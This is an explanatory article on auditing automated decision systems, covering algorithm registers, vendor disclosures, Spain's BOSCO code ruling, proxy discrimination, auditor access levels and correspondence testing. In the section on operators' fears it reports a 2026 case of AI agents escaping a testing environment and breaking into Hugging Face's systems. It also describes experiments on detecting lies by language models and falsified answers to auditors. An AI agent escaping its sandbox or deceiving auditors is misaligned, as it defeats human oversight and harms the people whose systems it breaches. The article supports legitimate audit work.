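# Algorithmic audits and black-box testing of automated decisions

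## Automated decisions, and what disclosure leaves unchecked

An automated decision system is software that classifies or scores people or cases, either to make a decision or to prepare one for a human. Welfare agencies use these systems to select claims for investigation, employers to rank applicants, lenders to predict who will repay, and retailers to set prices. The agency or company that uses a system is its operator. Often another firm, the vendor, built it.

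An audit of an automated decision system is an independent, documented examination against stated criteria. Much of the evidence comes from black-box tests, which use only the system's inputs and outputs. Governments have so far relied more on disclosure, in which the operator tells the public or the people affected that a system exists and how it should work.

### How a learned system reaches a decision

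Some systems apply rules that officials or programmers wrote, such as granting a discount if household income is below a set figure. Others learn their rules from past cases, and the steps are much the same whatever the purpose. Suppose a welfare office wants to find claims that contain overpayments.

The office first gathers old cases. Each is a row of inputs, x₁ to xₙ (income, household size, months since the last change of address), with a recorded outcome y, which is 1 if an investigator found an overpayment and 0 if not. Developers treat these recorded outcomes as the correct answers and call them the ground truth. A training program then searches for the numbers, called weights, that bring the model's output as close as possible to the recorded outcomes across all the old cases. In the simplest sort of model the output is a weighted sum:

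s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A large neural network has millions of weights or more and is harder to write out, but training has the same aim. When a new claim arrives, the model computes a score s from its inputs. The office flags the claim if s ≥ t, where t is a threshold. A flagged claim may then go to an investigator, or the payment may simply stop.

The final score does not show the choices people made in designing and running the system. Investigators can find overpayments only in claims they investigate. If they concentrated on one district for years, it will have more recorded overpayments than the others, whatever its residents did, and training turns that difference into a higher weight for the district. Staffing may also determine the threshold, t. An office that can handle 500 investigations a month sets t so that about 500 claims exceed it. If the office hires more investigators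 and lowers t, more people get letters even though the weights have not changed. An automated system also applies the same bias to everyone who claims, not just to one prejudiced caseworker's caseload.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People call these systems black boxes for two unrelated reasons. The operator or vendor may refuse to show how a system works, even if it is quite simple. A system may also be so complex that even a developer who can see every weight cannot follow how the inputs produce the score. Publishing a system ends the secrecy but does not reduce its complexity, so it may still be unintelligible.

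For somebody testing from outside, the practical matter is which inputs and outputs they can observe. There are four situations.

| What the tester can observe | Example | Consequence for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Refusal letters from applicants whose details are unknown | An extreme output may come from an extreme input that nobody saw, so it proves little |
| Outputs and some inputs | Search results on a platform that also uses each visitor's past behavior | The tester can find a correlation, but a hidden input may lie behind it |
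| All inputs and all outputs | An agency's full log of applications and scores | The tester can relate every output to the inputs that produced it |
| Everything, though too complex to follow | A neural network with published weights | The same tests work, and so do methods that look inside the model |

Most testing methods assume that the auditor has recorded every input and output, but it is easy to miss one. An auditor who overlooks an input will mistake its effects for those of the inputs she did record.

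### Notices, registers and impact assessments

The narrowest form of disclosure is a notice to the person concerned. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an operator that makes significant decisions solely by automated means must give the person meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. A good notice lets someone spot and contest a wrong input, such as an income figure from the wrong year. But because it covers only one case, a refused applicant cannot learn from it whether the system refuses people like her more often than others.

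A public register extends disclosure to all of an operator's systems. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 registers worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). Canada's federal government published its own register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies.

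Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read every Canadian entry. They counted the categorical fields, then coded the descriptions for what the algorithm does, the bureaucratic process around it and how much discretion staff keep. About 86 percent of the systems serve government employees rather than the public. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify the data used. Many describe tasks such as classification, where some error is unavoidable, without mentioning any limitation. The border agency's name-matching tool, SSAName3, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed, and produces ranked matches and security flags. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag, so an outsider cannot tell whether a match is a hint or triggers a mandatory check.

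The register has no entry named Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications, even though the tool had already drawn public criticism. Das and colleagues do not determine whether the department omitted it or listed it under another title. They examined only the text of the register, using one interpretive scheme, so their evidence shows what a reader can learn from the entries but not how well any of the 409 systems performs.

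Germany has at least five overlapping initiatives instead of a national register, and Peljto and colleagues examined the two main ones from outside. They based their checklists on the goals of a 2025 proposal for a national register, which Lorenz wrote and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published. They marked each platform "yes", "no" or "partially" on each item, or "no access" if an outsider could not verify it, as with internal quality checks.

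The federal administration's platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI), did reasonably well on basics such as a system's name, purpose and responsible institution, but badly on risk. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analyzed, and entries include a risk class without the reasoning behind it. In May 2026 the platform described 115 active systems and 205 in planning, decommissioning or other stages, all entered voluntarily. The second platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, is mainly a showcase for research and industry. It held 1,305 projects and no risk classifications. The charts need to be read with some care because the checklist gives every item equal weight, so a missing institutional logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment.

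The Dutch evidence that Peljto and colleagues review is more mixed. Nieuwenhuizen found in 2024 that over half of the municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and civil society groups told her the published information was of limited use to them. She did find a benefit inside the agencies, where filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was.

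Whoever designs a register also decides what it includes. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. The legal definition of AI can also exclude systems. Peljto and colleagues point out that the European Commission's guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the definition. A register that adopts this definition could therefore omit a weighted sum like the one above, even if it is used to decide who gets investigated.

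Impact assessments give more detail than register entries, and operators write them earlier. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, requires federal agencies to assess how an automated system may affect rights, fairness and administrative accountability, and to publish the results. A published assessment shows which harms the operator anticipated and what it planned to do about them. Very few are public. Das and colleagues cite a count that found government assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools. Even a complete assessment only predicts a system's effects, so the office in the overpayment example could assess its system honestly in January and still not know in June which claimants the system had been flagging.

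### What vendors tell their customers

Operators can disclose only what they know, and many buy their systems rather than build them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Brauneis and Goodman sent open records requests to forty-two US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their own algorithms, including the training data and the input features.

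One remedy is a standard questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions on matters such as training data, performance and intended use. Kuehnert and colleagues collected the 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a published rubric to score each FactSheet on a three-point scale, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people on the buying and selling sides.

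Vendors were best at describing what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top mark for this. For describing their training data, 22 got the lowest mark. One vendor said it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what the images showed. Performance results were missing from 21 FactSheets, 18 of which named a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure. Vendors that gave figures typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". No vendor reported a result on a public dataset that a buyer could use for comparison.

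The interviews help explain the pattern. Completed FactSheets are published in a searchable registry, and several vendors treated theirs as a sales page. They also worried about exposing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition reviews submissions mainly for completeness, so vendors face little penalty for vague answers. Some agency staff still found the forms useful for starting a conversation, because buyers can see from a thin answer what to ask next. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the documents work better as a starting point for further evaluation, including by third parties, than as evaluations themselves. The sample comes from one coalition and from vendors willing to take part, so the findings, if anything, probably make the industry look better than it is.

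### Source code and the BOSCO ruling

Most campaigners ask for no fuller disclosure than the program itself. Spain's Supreme Court granted that disclosure in September 2025, in a dispute over a discount on electricity bills.

The *bono social* is an electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. Since late 2017, electricity retailers have checked applicants with BOSCO, a program that the energy ministry provides. The retailer enters details of the applicant and the household. BOSCO then consults official records and returns a green or red flag, which the retailer must follow. BOSCO gives no reason for a red flag unless it could not complete the check.

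Existing beneficiaries had to register again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article from the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports that BOSCO approved close to 1.5 million people, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These totals alone do not show that the software was at fault, since people who never applied also widen the gap. Individual cases were stronger evidence. For example, BOSCO automatically rejected a widowed pensioner whose status qualified her even if her income exceeded the limit.

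Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that monitors public bodies, had built a web calculator that told people whether they were entitled to the discount. Users began to report that BOSCO had refused them even though the calculator found them eligible. The calculator was in effect a second implementation of the same legal rule, so the conflicting results indicated a fault somewhere but didn't show where it was.

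In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, the results of the tests against that specification, the source code, and any other document that would explain how the program works, according to El Derecho's legal commentary *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*. In February 2019 the national transparency council granted everything except the code. That year Civio reported significant errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. In 2021 and 2024, two courts upheld the refusal to release the code. They accepted the state's intellectual property claim and a ministry official's warning that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and reach databases on disability, tax and gender violence.

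The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts on 11 September 2025. Its judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), accepts that copyright covers BOSCO and that disclosure can carry security risks. The judges held that neither point settles the matter on its own, and that a court has to weigh the concrete harm against the public interest in access. They found that the state had not described the security risks in enough detail, and that outside scrutiny might expose weaknesses in time to fix them. In favour of access, they considered that the program decides on a social right, gives no reasons and repeats any error across all similar applicants. Civio (2025) reports that the judges also noted that no independent authority supervises such programs under current law.

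The Tribunal Supremo held that the functional description Civio already had from the program's owner was not enough, because only the algorithm itself lets anyone check exactly whether its instructions match the legal conditions for the discount. The judges distinguished this from the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision, which does not create a duty to release code but does not rule one out.

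Access was still not routine after the ruling. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) reported that Civio was preparing new requests and planned to map which administrations were not complying with the ruling. A month later, *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (Civio, 2026) reported that the regional government of Galicia had refused to release the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. The region argued that it would lose its return on investment if the model were published, and cited security problems without specifying them.

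### Why a published rule still has to run

BOSCO is close to the ideal case for disclosing source code. People wrote its rules, and a decree sets out what those rules must be, so a reader can compare the code with the decree. The Tribunal Supremo described algorithms in general as chains of preset instructions, which fits BOSCO well but fits a learned system poorly.

For a learned system, programmers mostly write the training program. Running the same program on two cities' records produces two sets of weights, and so two different rules. Someone who reads the code learns how the office searched for a rule, but needs the trained weights to learn which rule it found. The weights are readable when the rule is a weighted sum of five inputs, but in a large network they are a long list of numbers, and no decree specifies what each one should be.

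Suppose, though, that the rule is short and entirely public. A welfare office announces that it scores claims as follows, and investigates any claim with 3 points or more:

- 2 points if the claimant's income changed in the past year
- 2 points if the claimant lives in postcode 4100
- 1 point if a document is missing

The rule does not use ethnicity, which is a protected attribute (the law forbids discrimination based on it). The rule could be applied to a hypothetical town with two ethnic groups, A and B. In each group, 30 percent of claimants had a change of income and, independently, 20 percent have a document missing. The groups differ only in where they live, with 10 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B in postcode 4100.

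A resident of 4100 starts with 2 points, so either a change of income or a missing document is enough for a flag. The chance of at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 percent. Someone living elsewhere needs both, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent. The flag rates follow:

- Group A: (0.1 × 44%) + (0.9 × 6%) = 9.8 percent
- Group B: (0.6 × 44%) + (0.4 × 6%) = 28.8 percent

The office investigates members of group B almost three times as often, although the two groups have similar incomes and paperwork. The postcode is acting as a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The same rule may be harmless in a town where 20 percent of each group lives in 4100, because it flags 13.6 percent of each group there. The rule's text is identical in both towns, so to find the difference somebody has to run the rule on the population, or examine the decisions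 it has already produced, and has to know who belongs to which group. Whether a gap of 19 points is unlawful depends, among other things, on whether living in 4100 really predicts overpayments.

Disclosure is still necessary. Nobody can audit a system without knowing that it exists, and Chinook's absence from the Canadian register shows that public lists may be incomplete. Auditors also need documents to answer legal questions. Enough test cases would reveal that living in postcode 4100 raises a score, but not whether a statute lets the agency use postcodes or automate the decision at all. If the operator has put in writing what its system should do, auditors can also hold it to that.

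### The case for building systems that outsiders can check

In the 2017 law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues argued that neither disclosure nor later testing is enough unless engineers design the system from the start so that it can be checked.

They give several reasons not to rely on disclosure. Publishing a rule can defeat its purpose, because taxpayers who know exactly what triggers an audit can arrange their returns to avoid one. The data behind a decision may be private. Code is hard to read, even for experts, and a reader has no guarantee that the published version produced a given decision. Disclosure is also not enough when a decision involves chance. The United States awards some immigrant visas by lottery, and an unsuccessful entrant cannot tell from the source code whether the official repeated the draw until a friend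 won.

Testing from outside is limited by the number of possible inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 different applicants, and forty allow more than a trillion. A tester can try only a tiny share of these, so a program can pass every test and still behave badly on a combination nobody tried. Inspecting the program itself does not fully solve this problem, because computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behavior. If the operator kept no record of the version it ran or the data it used, an auditor who arrives a year later may have nothing to examine.

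The alternative uses cryptography. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a commitment to its rule, which is a string of characters computed from the rule and a secret key. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but it will not match if the operator later substitutes another. The operator commits to each applicant's data in the same way. With each decision, it then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives this result, while keeping both hidden. A court or oversight body can later order the operator to reveal what it committed to. For a lottery, the operator can also commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with numbers drawn in public, so that neither the operator nor whoever draws the public numbers controls the outcome.

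Kroll and colleagues call this guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that the operator fixed its rule beforehand and applied the same one to everybody. The guarantee is valuable, and neither a register nor an outside test provides it. But a system can meet this standard and still discriminate. Even if the welfare office proved that it scored all its claimants by the published rule, group B would still face nearly three times as many investigations. Kroll and colleagues treat discrimination as a separate problem and want designers to build safeguards against it into the system too.

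The argument against testing is stronger for some questions than for others. Random tests will almost certainly miss a rare hidden rule, such as one that rejects a particular family. But a good sample of real cases is enough to estimate how often the system flags each group, without trying a trillion combinations. The easiest part of the proposal to implement, which requires no cryptography, is to store the system version, inputs and result for every decision. These records make a later audit far easier.

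### From a single test to an audit

Engineers and auditors use "test" and "audit" for different things. The 1990 glossary of the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and computer engineers, defines testing as running a system or component under specified conditions, observing or recording the results, and evaluating some aspect of it. Entering a fictitious claim and noting the score is a test, provided the tester knows beforehand what she is looking for.

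An audit is wider than a test, which usually supplies part of the audit's evidence alongside documents and interviews. ISO 19011, the international standard on auditing management systems, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audited party meets the audit criteria. Civio's calculator met only part of this definition. It came from an independent organization and compared BOSCO's answers with the law, but the evidence came from whichever users happened to complain, so it could not show how often BOSCO went wrong or for whom. Independence is stricter in a third-party audit, where the operator neither employs nor hires the auditor.

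When the evidence comes from inputs and outputs, the work runs through five steps.

1. **Access.** The auditor settles how to reach the system: by submitting invented applications, say, or by obtaining the office's past decisions. What the operator permits and what the law can compel set the bounds here.
2. **Data collection.** She gathers inputs with their matching outputs. For the postcode rule that means claims, scores and flags, plus some source of information on ethnicity, which the office may never have recorded.
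3. **Cleaning.** She removes duplicates, deals with missing entries and separates cases that different versions of the system decided. Dropping every incomplete file would be a mistake in this example, because a missing document is one of the things that earns points.
4. **Analysis.** Only now do the tests proper take place. She might compare the two groups' flag rates, or change the postcode in otherwise identical claims and see whether the flag changes.
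5. **Communication.** She reports the results in a form her audience can use. The office needs the failing cases in order to repair the rule. A claimant who is contesting an investigation needs to know whether the postcode tipped her own score over the threshold, and the figure of 28.8 percent will not tell her that.

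## How much an auditor is allowed to see

An auditor's access limits what they can find out. One who has only a welfare office's yearly totals can learn much less than one who can enter invented claims into its system, and neither can see which past cases the system was trained on.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor submits inputs of their choice and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and the values it computes on the way to an answer, and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as documents, training data, source code and the operator's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing*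 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that this last kind is separate from the others, so an auditor may have every document and still be unable to run the system.

Many auditors have less than black-box access because they cannot choose the inputs. They work from totals the operator publishes or from a file of its past decisions. For a welfare office that scores claims, the levels of access compare as follows.

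| What the auditor gets | A question it can settle | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals for each group | Does the office flag group B more often than group A? | Does the gap remain among claimants with similar incomes and paperwork? |
| Past decisions, one row per claim | Did similar claims from different postcodes get different flags? | How would the system treat a combination that nobody has submitted? |
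| The right to submit queries | Does changing only the postcode change the flag on this claim? | Is there a rare combination, still untried, that always triggers a flag? |
| Scores or probabilities | How much does the postcode add to this claim's score? | Which internal calculations produced the score? |
| White-box access | Do the model's internal values reveal a claimant's ethnicity? | Why did the office decide to use postcodes? |
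| Outside-the-box access | Did the office know about the gap before it launched the system? | Does the system in use behave as the documents describe? |

Totals reveal little about any one person, and the office can protect people further by adding a little random noise to each figure. But the office does the counting, so the auditor has to trust its results. A file of past decisions lets her do the counting herself, if the file is good enough. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. They found that an operator can make an auditor's estimates much less reliable by removing or anonymizing parts of the records to protect privacy.

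Scores can let a tester detect an effect that doesn't change the final decision. Under the postcode rule, a claim with a change of income and a missing document gets 3 points outside postcode 4100 and 5 points inside it. The office flags the claim either way, so a tester who sees only flags would find that the postcode made no difference to it. With the scores, she would see the 2 extra points immediately.

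The weights of a large network are unreadable as a list, but an auditor with white-box access can use them to calculate how a tiny change to each input would change the output. This helps her search for inputs that make the system fail. She can also train a small classifier on the model's internal values to find out what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of sample conversations.

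Published source code may leave out more than the trained weights. In 2023, the social media company X published much of the code that selects posts for its users' timelines, and it released a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through some 615,000 lines. They found 13 dead ends, where code in live use depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. For example, one line reduces the ranking of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The default factor is 0.75, but X can override it in the running system, so a reader can't tell how much X actually demotes these posts. The release also contained 36 references to parameters in old code that the current system no longer reaches. An auditor who did not check whether that code was still in use would have counted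 them as dead ends too.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, as Kroll and colleagues also pointed out, so the findings depend on which inputs they choose, and finding no fault does not rule one out. Auditors can also look for evidence that a fault is absent by studying the model's internal workings, although Casper and colleagues admit that the methods for doing this are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model.

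An auditor with black-box access also cannot see how a system is put together. If an office runs a filter before its model, the auditor sees only their combined effect and cannot tell the office which one to repair. Methods that explain a decision using only inputs and outputs often fail to identify its real causes. An operator who knows the tests in advance can change the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

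Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, base their position on what an auditor can learn from each kind of access about the particular system in use. Training data is of limited help, because developers can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness from the same data. The training procedure has the same limitation, though it can reveal choices that somebody should question. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Auditors who saw the procedure early might have made Facebook justify the weighting, but they could not have established from it what the finished system would show people.

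An auditor can establish that only from the trained model, and black-box access is the most limited form of access to it, so Cen and Alur consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit. Black-box access exposes less of the operator's technology and data than deeper access does. The auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, even before launch. She can also use the same test on different systems, and need not redesign it when the developer replaces a weighted sum with a neural network, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

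Cen and Alur add that software suits this kind of test better than people do. Hiring managers who know about an audit can hide their preferences, but they write that repeated queries to an AI system are guaranteed to show how it would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the operator sends the queries to the system it really uses and passes the answers back unchanged, and they themselves list manipulation among the problems still to solve.

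The two papers conflict less than Casper and colleagues' title suggests. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests are not always sufficient. Such tests cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not show how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but want auditors to have more access. The two papers disagree about the value of an audit that relies on queries alone. Cen and Alur see it as a minimum that regulators could demand widely at a reasonable cost. Casper and colleagues fear that a weak audit earns a system undeserved trust, and that black-box access, once customary, will become the most that auditors ever get.

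Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence comes from large generative models, where an auditor may need to retrain the model to find out whether it still contains dangerous knowledge. This problem matters little for software that only scores benefit claims, but their points about hidden rules and doctored answers do apply to such software.

Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide how much further access an audit needs, which is to treat it as a hypothesis test. The auditor writes the requirement as a function g of the system f, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. If the law allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between groups A and B, the function would be:

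g(f) = |flag rate of A − flag rate of B| − 0.05

The postcode rule gives 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14, so it fails. In a real audit the rates are uncertain, and it matters who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor must produce enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and the operator gains by releasing as little as possible. If the law presumes that the system doesn't comply, the operator must supply the evidence, which gives it a reason to offer more access.

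### An experiment with simulated auditors

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps an auditor. They simulated each auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which receives whatever a real auditor with a given level of access would receive and learns from examples to answer the audit question. They varied the depth of the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it had, and the number of weights in the probe, which represents the auditor's computing capacity.

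One task was to estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of receiving a given output. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. To produce a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalized others. The probe had between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap of a previously unseen classifier.

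Seeing further into the classifier reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had about 10,000 weights or more. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. An error of 0.10 would be more than half the welfare office's gap of 0.19. Goyal and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The outputs already contain the necessary information, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

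The results were very different when the probe had to detect false answers. In this test, a dishonest operator answers a query about one case with the model's response to another, as if the welfare office were asked about one claimant and sent back another's result. The researchers picked a substitute case that resembled the original but for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence.

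The probes were evaluated by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.50. Probes that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing capacity they had, because a yes or no contains no information about the case that produced it. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output (a layer is one stage of the network's calculation) added 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. The total is roughly 0.69, which is better than guessing but still unreliable.

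These figures depend on how carefully the operator cheats. In another version of the experiment, the researchers took the nearest case with the opposite prediction without matching the confidence. Those cases lay close to the classifier's threshold, and a probe with access to the raw score detected them almost perfectly.

The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added very little. Probes with full access scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new types, so even an auditor with complete access can train a probe that recognizes one type of lie rather than lying in general.

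The fairness and false-answer tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data, so their exact figures can't be assumed to hold for a real fraud model. The results are also lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve, since another method might do better with the same access. Even the 0.50 is a lower bound, because an auditor who already knew the true output for some of her queries could recognize a false answer without further access. The experiment also left out documents, logs and training data. Auditors can still use the results when negotiating access. An operator that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead if the auditor wants to measure the size of a gap, but more queries of the same kind may not help her determine whether the operator is answering honestly.

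### What operators fear, and what the compromises cost

Operators resist deeper access, citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Past decisions contain details about real people, and a leaked model could help someone find its weaknesses or misuse it. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train an imitation. Casper and colleagues point out that operators may also want to avoid a thorough audit because it can expose poor performance and lead to legal liability.

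One compromise is a secure room on the operator's premises, where the auditor examines the system without taking a copy away. Nuclear inspection works similarly, and Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out the controls for such a room. The auditor works on a virtual desktop in a separate part of the network, without copy and paste, external drives or screen capture, and the system logs everything she does.

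These controls protect the operator's secrets, but the operator still controls the building, the equipment and possibly the timetable. It could also learn from the logs which weaknesses the auditor was looking for. Goyal and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Even if they answered all seven questions well, readers cannot know what they would have asked if they had been free to choose.

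Another compromise puts an intermediary between the auditor and the data. The nonprofit OpenMined built PySyft, a software tool, for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. The company loaded data on its recommendations onto a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data for developing their code. The researchers submitted the finished code with an explanation, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. They learned that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without ever seeing the underlying records. LinkedIn opened a dataset of about 70 million rows to remote queries in the same program, according to OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software.

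A later trial tried out a method that also protects the auditor's secrets. The UK AI Safety Institute wanted to test a model from the AI company Anthropic with questions about biology, without either party seeing the other's material. For the trial, they used public stand-ins, the old model GPT-2 and a set of public questions. They placed both in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that issues certificates showing which code it ran. The test took less than two hours.

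The approval step weakens these arrangements. In every deployment Beers and Toner describe, the owner of the system could refuse any question. A favorable answer is therefore less convincing than it would be if the auditor could choose the questions freely, because the public may never hear about the ones the owner refused. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require owners to accept important research. The software also cannot yet guarantee that the owner loaded the right material. The paper mentions checks for deleted logs and substituted models only as a possible future addition.

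A supervised interface gives the auditor more freedom. She works remotely and can run almost any analysis on the model, including its internal values, but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The interface is difficult to design because some permitted results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, while blocking too much would stop her from doing her work. They suggest letting the operator object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections. The audit is less credible under this arrangement because the operator still runs the interface, chooses its functions and can recognize the auditor's requests, which would make it easier to treat them differently from ordinary ones.

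Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always disclose their access and methods. Two auditors may both report that they found no discrimination, even though one chose her own queries and the other used a list the operator had approved.

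## Where the test cases come from

Auditors who can choose their own queries usually submit two cases that differ in one trait and compare the answers, a method older than the software they now use it to test.

### Matched pairs before computers

US government economists developed the audit method in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). Testers of different races asked about the same apartment, and researchers compared how the landlord treated them. But two people always differ in more than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may behave in a way that provokes it. Correspondence tests avoid both problems by using written applications. Researchers prepare equally good applications, randomly assign them names such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies.

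For a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with applications from fictitious people. Applicants with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. The callback gap was 1.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between employers and occupations, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). These experiments waste the time of honest employers, who don't know they are taking part, but researchers have generally accepted this because the evidence is so important.

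The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of an automated system usually examines only that system. Testers can also match applications more closely when they audit software. An employer would probably notice two identical résumés under different names, so researchers vary the applications and compare averages. A tester can give software thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

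### Who controls the inputs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five ways to audit an online platform: reading its code, surveying its users, scraping (collecting its pages or answers with an automated script), creating fake accounts, and recruiting people as testers. They treat records that users donate as a more thorough kind of survey. They leave out questioning the platform because they do not expect a guilty one to disclose its offenses. However, auditors with legal powers or the operator's cooperation can work from the operator's records.

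| Source of cases | Who controls the inputs | What the auditor can vary | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Nobody, because the program does not run | Nothing | Some faults appear only with real data |
| Survey of users | Users, in their ordinary use | Whom to ask | Faulty memory and unwillingness to answer |
| Donated records | Users, in their ordinary use | Whom to recruit | Volunteers differ from other users |
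| Scraping | The auditor | Search terms and other open fields | The requests may not resemble a real user's |
| Fake accounts | The auditor | Whole profiles | Invented accounts lack a real history |
| Recruited testers | The auditor writes the tasks, and testers use their own devices | Tasks, locations, assumed identities | Testers' own histories affect the answers |
| Operator's records | The operator and its past applicants | Which past cases to compare | The operator selects what to record and release |

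People who read code to find out what it does may still need test cases. The discussion site Reddit published its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what part of it did. One way they investigated was to feed data into that part and look at the results.

Surveys and donated records show what real people encountered, but they rarely show why, because users who got worse results may also have searched for different things. Sandvig and colleagues cite surveys on other subjects in which up to half of the answers did not match people's measured behavior. A browser plug-in can save each page so that people don't have to remember what they saw. But people may still refuse to share records about their health or money, and the auditor needs enough volunteers from every group she wants to compare.

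Fake accounts give an auditor the most control, but a large number of them could disturb the system she is studying. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to hire testers through an online marketplace for small tasks, partly because automated access carried more legal risk in the United States.

The operator's records cover real applicants, but they can be hard to interpret. In their review of recruitment software, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that records of user behavior mix up exposure, preference and qualification. If a recruiter never contacted a candidate, he may have judged her unsuitable, or the system may have ranked her so low that he never saw her.

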